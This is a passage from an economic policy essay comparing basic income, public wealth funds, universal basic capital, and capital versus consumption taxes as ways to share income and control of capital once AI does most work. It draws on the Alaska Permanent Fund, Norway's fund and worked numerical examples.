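Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control over capital each one gives citizens. Philanthropy gives them none. Under a universal basic income, the government pays everyone cash. A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of investments that a government owns on its citizens' behalf. Universal basic capital gives people income-earning assets of their own, such as shares in an index fund. The strongest version adds a device for switching equipment off.

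| Scheme | Who controls the companies | What a citizen can do if payments stop |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Existing owners | Appeal to the donors |
| Basic income | Existing owners | Vote for a government that will pay; sue if the law guarantees the payment |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Existing owners and the government, according to their votes | Vote for a government that will pay or will use its shares to demand dividends |
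| Universal basic capital | Existing owners and citizens, according to their votes | Vote against the directors, sue, or sell the shares if the law allows it |
| Basic capital with off switches | As above | All of these, or stop the equipment |

The ranking measures only control, though most families would prefer a basic income of $50,000 a year to shares that pay $500. Trammell and Ho also accept that control has several dimensions. A democratic government that voted its fund's shares aggressively might influence companies more than millions of small shareholders who never vote.

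Shares have an advantage over taxes when a company moves abroad. A government can tax a company only while it does business in the country, but shareholders can claim their dividends wherever it goes. Shares offer less protection against a citizen's own government. If the government cancels her shares and the courts allow it, her only recourse is her vote, just as it would be if the government cancelled a basic income.

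A basic income could weaken owners politically if the taxes that paid for it left them less to spend on campaigns, but the effect might be small. Elon Musk spent such a tiny part of his fortune on politics in 2026 that he could afford to spend the same amount again after losing half his wealth. He has endorsed a basic income, according to Trammell and Ho, and it would leave him in control of SpaceX.

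### A fund that owns a tenth of everything

Suppose a public fund owns 10 percent of all capital, capital earns 90 percent of national income, and the fund divides all its returns equally among the population. Each person receives 10 percent of 90 percent, or 9 percent of average income. If average income is $90,000, the payment is $8,100 a year. If output grows tenfold, the payment rises to $81,000.

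The fund would make a large difference to people who own little. At a capital share of 90 percent, the poorer half of US households could be left with about 3 percent of national income. If the fund acquired its tenth of the capital from all owners in proportion to their wealth, those households would receive 7.4 percent instead.

But the fund can pay $81,000 only if it still owns a tenth of all capital after the economy has grown, and a fund that pays out all its returns doesn't grow. In Korinek and Suh's full-automation scenarios, households eventually invest 56 percent of output. If private owners do this and the fund doesn't, its share of capital shrinks. The payment then depends on what the government does:

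| Policy | Payment per person now | Payment after tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| The fund pays out everything, and the government keeps adding capital to maintain its 10 percent | $8,100 | $81,000 |
| The fund pays out everything, and nobody adds to it | $8,100 | $8,100 |
| The fund reinvests at the same rate as private owners and pays out the rest | $3,060 | $30,600 |

A government that wants a large payment later must therefore accept a smaller one now or keep adding new money to the fund. Voters who have just lost their wages may not want to wait for the larger payment.

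In every case, private owners keep 90 percent of the capital and their voting majority. Under Meta's share structure, a fund with a tenth of the stock, all in one-vote shares, would have about 4.5 percent of the votes, and Mark Zuckerberg would keep his majority. The fund would have more influence at a company like Microsoft, where no single shareholder holds a majority, but politicians would decide how to cast its votes. A governing party could use them to protect the public or to get jobs for its friends.

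### What Alaskans and Norwegians receive

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Its constitution requires part of the state's resource revenue to go into the Permanent Fund, which grew from a first deposit of $734,000 to $91.9 billion, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state as it grows* (2026). The fund returned 12.42 percent in its latest financial year and sent $3.8 billion to the state government, about two-thirds of the revenue the legislature can spend as it likes.

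In October 2026, nearly 600,000 Alaskans began receiving a $1,000 dividend from the state's Permanent Fund, plus $200 for energy costs (*Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief*, 2026). The fund holds about $150,000 for each of them. A formula in state law would have paid each person roughly $3,800 (Smith, 2026, *Alaska House passes draft operating budget with a $1,500 PFD*), but that would have cost nearly $2.5 billion and required the state to spend its savings. The House voted for $1,500 instead, and the Senate cut this to $1,000. The Alaska Legislative Finance Division puts the cost of the $1,000 dividend at $674 million. The Juneau Independent reports that it matched the previous year's dividend, which was the lowest ever after inflation.

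Legislators can ignore the formula because of a court ruling on Governor Bill Walker's 2016 veto of almost half of the dividend. The state's supreme court upheld the veto, according to the Alaska Department of Law's *Alaska Supreme Court Upholds Governor's Veto* (2017). The court wrote that the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs," according to iNFOnews.

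Alaskans still benefit from the money they don't receive as cash. The state has no personal income tax or sales tax, and Smith reports that the fund supplies more than 60 percent of the state's general-purpose budget, which pays for schools, health care and firefighting. But a resident who would rather have the other $2,800 in cash can't claim it in court. She can only try to elect different legislators or change the constitution. Alaska's experience suggests that a public fund can survive for decades while the payment citizens expect from it shrinks.

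Norway's fund was worth over $1.7 trillion in April 2025, according to Drago and Laine. The government spends some of the returns on public services instead of sending checks, so Norwegians receive something closer to what Trammell and Ho call universal basic services. Because the fund invests only abroad, Norwegians can profit from American AI companies even if Norway never produces a leading one. But the fund usually owns too small a percentage of each company to control it.

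Both funds operate in places where most adults still work and vote. They are good evidence that a democracy can own a lot of capital without wasting it, but they don't show whether a government would keep sharing the returns with citizens whose work it no longer needed.

### Shares for everyone

Universal basic capital could avoid Alaska's yearly fight over the dividend, because each person would own the shares and the payment would rise with company profits. Growiec and colleagues find that a basic income funded by a tax on capital could in principle produce the same distribution of income. But the tax would not change who owns the capital, and owners would have a reason to lobby for the basic income to grow more slowly than their profits.

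Owners of AI capital could erode a basic income without abolishing it. Suppose capital income grows 18 percent a year, and owners persuade the government to raise the basic income by only 3 percent a year. After ten years, the ratio of the basic income to capital income would be about a quarter of what it was, although nobody's payment was ever cut.

Growiec and colleagues argue that people must not be able to sell their basic capital or buy other people's. Otherwise, families might sell it in a bad year, and ownership would concentrate again. But shareholders who can't sell have one less way to put pressure on a badly run company.

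An easier policy would be to pay everyone cash and let them buy shares if they want to. Ava White (2026), in *How to make the most of this year's $1,200 Permanent Fund check*, quotes a financial adviser who recommends saving a third of the money. That $400 would have bought four Anthropic shares at the offering price. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a government might provide the shares itself:

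- People may save too little because they are used to living on wages.
- A large public fund can invest more cheaply and buy into private companies that small savers can't.
- Widespread ownership protects everyone from a few dominant owners, so a person who sells her shares also makes her neighbors less safe.

The last reason applies only if the shares carry real votes and people use them. A government could easily distribute non-voting shares like the ones Amazon and Google hold in Anthropic. Basic capital would then spread the income but leave control with the same people.

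In July 2025, Congress enacted a small version of basic capital. The US government offers $1,000 to each American child born from 2025 through 2028, in an account that invests in US shares. Families can generally add up to $5,000 a year, and children can't withdraw the money before they turn 18. With about 3.6 million births a year, the government's deposits would total roughly $14 billion, or 0.03 percent of the shares and mutual funds that US households own.

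If share prices rose tenfold, a child with only the government's deposit would have $10,000, while a child whose parents added the maximum every year would have received $90,000 in contributions before any growth. The accounts could therefore widen the gap between rich and poor children, even though they give more children some capital. They also do nothing for adults who lose their wages in the next few years. Fund managers, rather than the children or their parents, will usually cast the votes attached to the shares.

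Other recent proposals go much further. Growiec and colleagues describe a 2025 plan by M. B. Garman that would make large companies give part of their stock to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. The amount could depend on a company's sales in the country, so it couldn't avoid contributing by moving its headquarters. In October 2025, Anthropic published a list of policy ideas that included national funds with stakes in AI, for use if AI disrupted the economy quickly.

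In *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes that countries limit how many robots and AI chips companies can make. Governments would auction production permits and pay the proceeds to citizens. This would be harder to evade than a tax on profits, because companies would have to pay before they built anything. But as Growiec and colleagues point out, the companies would still own the machines, so the plan works like a capital tax combined with a basic income.

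### Taxing capital or taxing spending

Trammell and Patel want governments to tax capital heavily, at rates that rise with wealth. They think this will be essentially the only way to limit inequality once capital earns nearly all income. Albrecht replies that such a tax would hurt workers as long as their wages depend on having machines to work with. Savers want a certain return after tax, and if they can't get it, they save less. Companies then have less equipment, workers produce less, and wages fall. A worldwide tax would stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but they could still spend it.

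Suppose, for example, that workers receive 60 of every 100 in income and owners receive 40. Capital loses 10 percent of its value each year and savers require a 3 percent return after depreciation, so capital must return 13 percent before depreciation. If the government then takes half of owners' income after depreciation, capital must return 16 percent to leave savers with the same 3. With an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of 1, the country eventually has 29 percent less capital, and wages fall from 60 to 52. The tax raises only 6.5, so workers would be worse off even if they received all of it.

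This result assumes that savers won't accept even a slightly lower return, and it takes time to appear. Existing machines are still there when the tax begins, so workers who receive the revenue could gain for some years before they lose.

Albrecht's objection fails if more capital no longer raises wages, as in Korinek and Suh's full-automation scenarios. Taxing capital then slows growth without lowering wages. People who own nothing gain from the payments at first, but slower growth means later payments come from a smaller economy.

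Trammell and Patel accept that taxing capital could slow growth much more than it would today. Suppose capital returns 20 percent a year and owners reinvest three-quarters of what they keep. Without a tax, capital grows 15 percent a year. If the government takes 4 percent of all capital each year and gives the money to people who spend it, capital grows 12 percent a year. After 20 years, the economy is about 41 percent smaller than it would have been without the tax, though still almost ten times its original size. Trammell and Patel think the slower growth is worth accepting to keep both income and power widely spread.

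A tax on spending avoids most of this damage. Suppose a saver has $100 and can earn 10 percent a year. With a 25 percent sales tax, she can buy $80 worth of goods today or $88 worth next year, so waiting still gets her 10 percent more. A 50 percent tax on her investment income would reduce that gain to 5 percent. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) therefore recommends taxing consumption as the main source of revenue once wages have shrunk but people still do most of the consuming. If the government pays out the revenue in equal amounts per person, even a flat tax redistributes from people who spend a lot to people who spend little.

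The weakness of a consumption tax is that the richest owners spend only a small part of their wealth. An owner who spends 1 percent of her fortune each year would lose 0.25 percent of it to a 25 percent sales tax. If her fortune grew by 19 percent without the tax, it would grow by almost as much with it. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel agree that a flat consumption tax is efficient when capital drives growth, but they expect ownership to keep concentrating. A tax with higher rates for big spenders would slow this more, unless the rich could put off spending until a government lowered the tax.

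The best tax therefore depends on what the economy looks like and what the government wants:

| Situation | Better choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wages still rise with the amount of capital | Consumption tax | It raises money without discouraging investment |
| Wages no longer depend on the amount of capital, and the goal is to pay everyone an income | Consumption tax, if owners spend enough | It slows growth least |
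| Wages no longer depend on the amount of capital, and the goal is to limit large fortunes | Progressive capital tax | It reaches wealth that owners never spend |

Korinek and Lockwood also consider a case in which AI systems use most resources for purposes other than human consumption. Taxing people's spending would then raise little revenue, so governments would have to tax the systems' capital directly. In a simple model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists often put at around 4 percent a year.

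Governments can also tax rent at high rates without discouraging useful investment, but rent is hard to identify. Suppose ten investors each put $1 billion into AI companies, nine lose everything and one ends up with $15 billion. The winner's profit looks like rent, but the group earned only 50 percent, and a tax that took most of the winner's gain might have stopped all ten from investing.

Land and minerals are easier to tax because nobody can move them abroad. But at an average income of $90,000, taxing away the entire 5 percent of total income that comes from natural resources would provide only $4,500 a year per person.

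### Buying in before wages fall

Korinek and Lockwood include public funds and universal basic capital among the measures to take before most people lose their wages. They see both partly as insurance. If AI's effects turn out to be modest, people keep their wages and own some ordinary shares. If AI replaces most work, the shares become valuable just when people need the income.

Waiting could make the insurance much more expensive. US households own about $53 trillion in shares and mutual funds, so a government could buy almost 1 percent of them today with $500 billion. If prices rose tenfold first, the same sum would buy less than 0.1 percent. But buying early is risky, as the recent fall in chip shares showed. If the government paid for the shares with a consumption tax, much of the money would come from people who live on wages, for whom the fund would be a form of compulsory saving.

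Waiting might have a political advantage. Trammell and Patel expect democracies to redistribute more easily once AI does the work, partly because governments will no longer need to reward people for effort. Drago and Laine don't trust institutions alone to hold up that long. They would rather develop AI that keeps people useful and that individual users control. Such AI would preserve some bargaining power for a while, but it can't replace ownership if AI eventually does all the work better without human help.

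Citizens have more leverage to demand ownership while they still have jobs, because they can back up their votes by striking and governments depend on taxing their pay. Voters without wages could still demand ownership later, as retired people now defend their pensions. But if they had lost those other sources of leverage, they would have to rely almost entirely on elections, and owners would by then have more to lose and more money to spend on resisting.

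Whatever people gain now would still have to last after they lose the bargaining power that won it. A basic income that a legislature can cut every year is as hard to trust as the elite's promises in Acemoglu and Robinson's account of the vote. Shares in citizens' own names would be harder to take back, especially if a constitution protected them and they carried enough votes to remove a company's directors.
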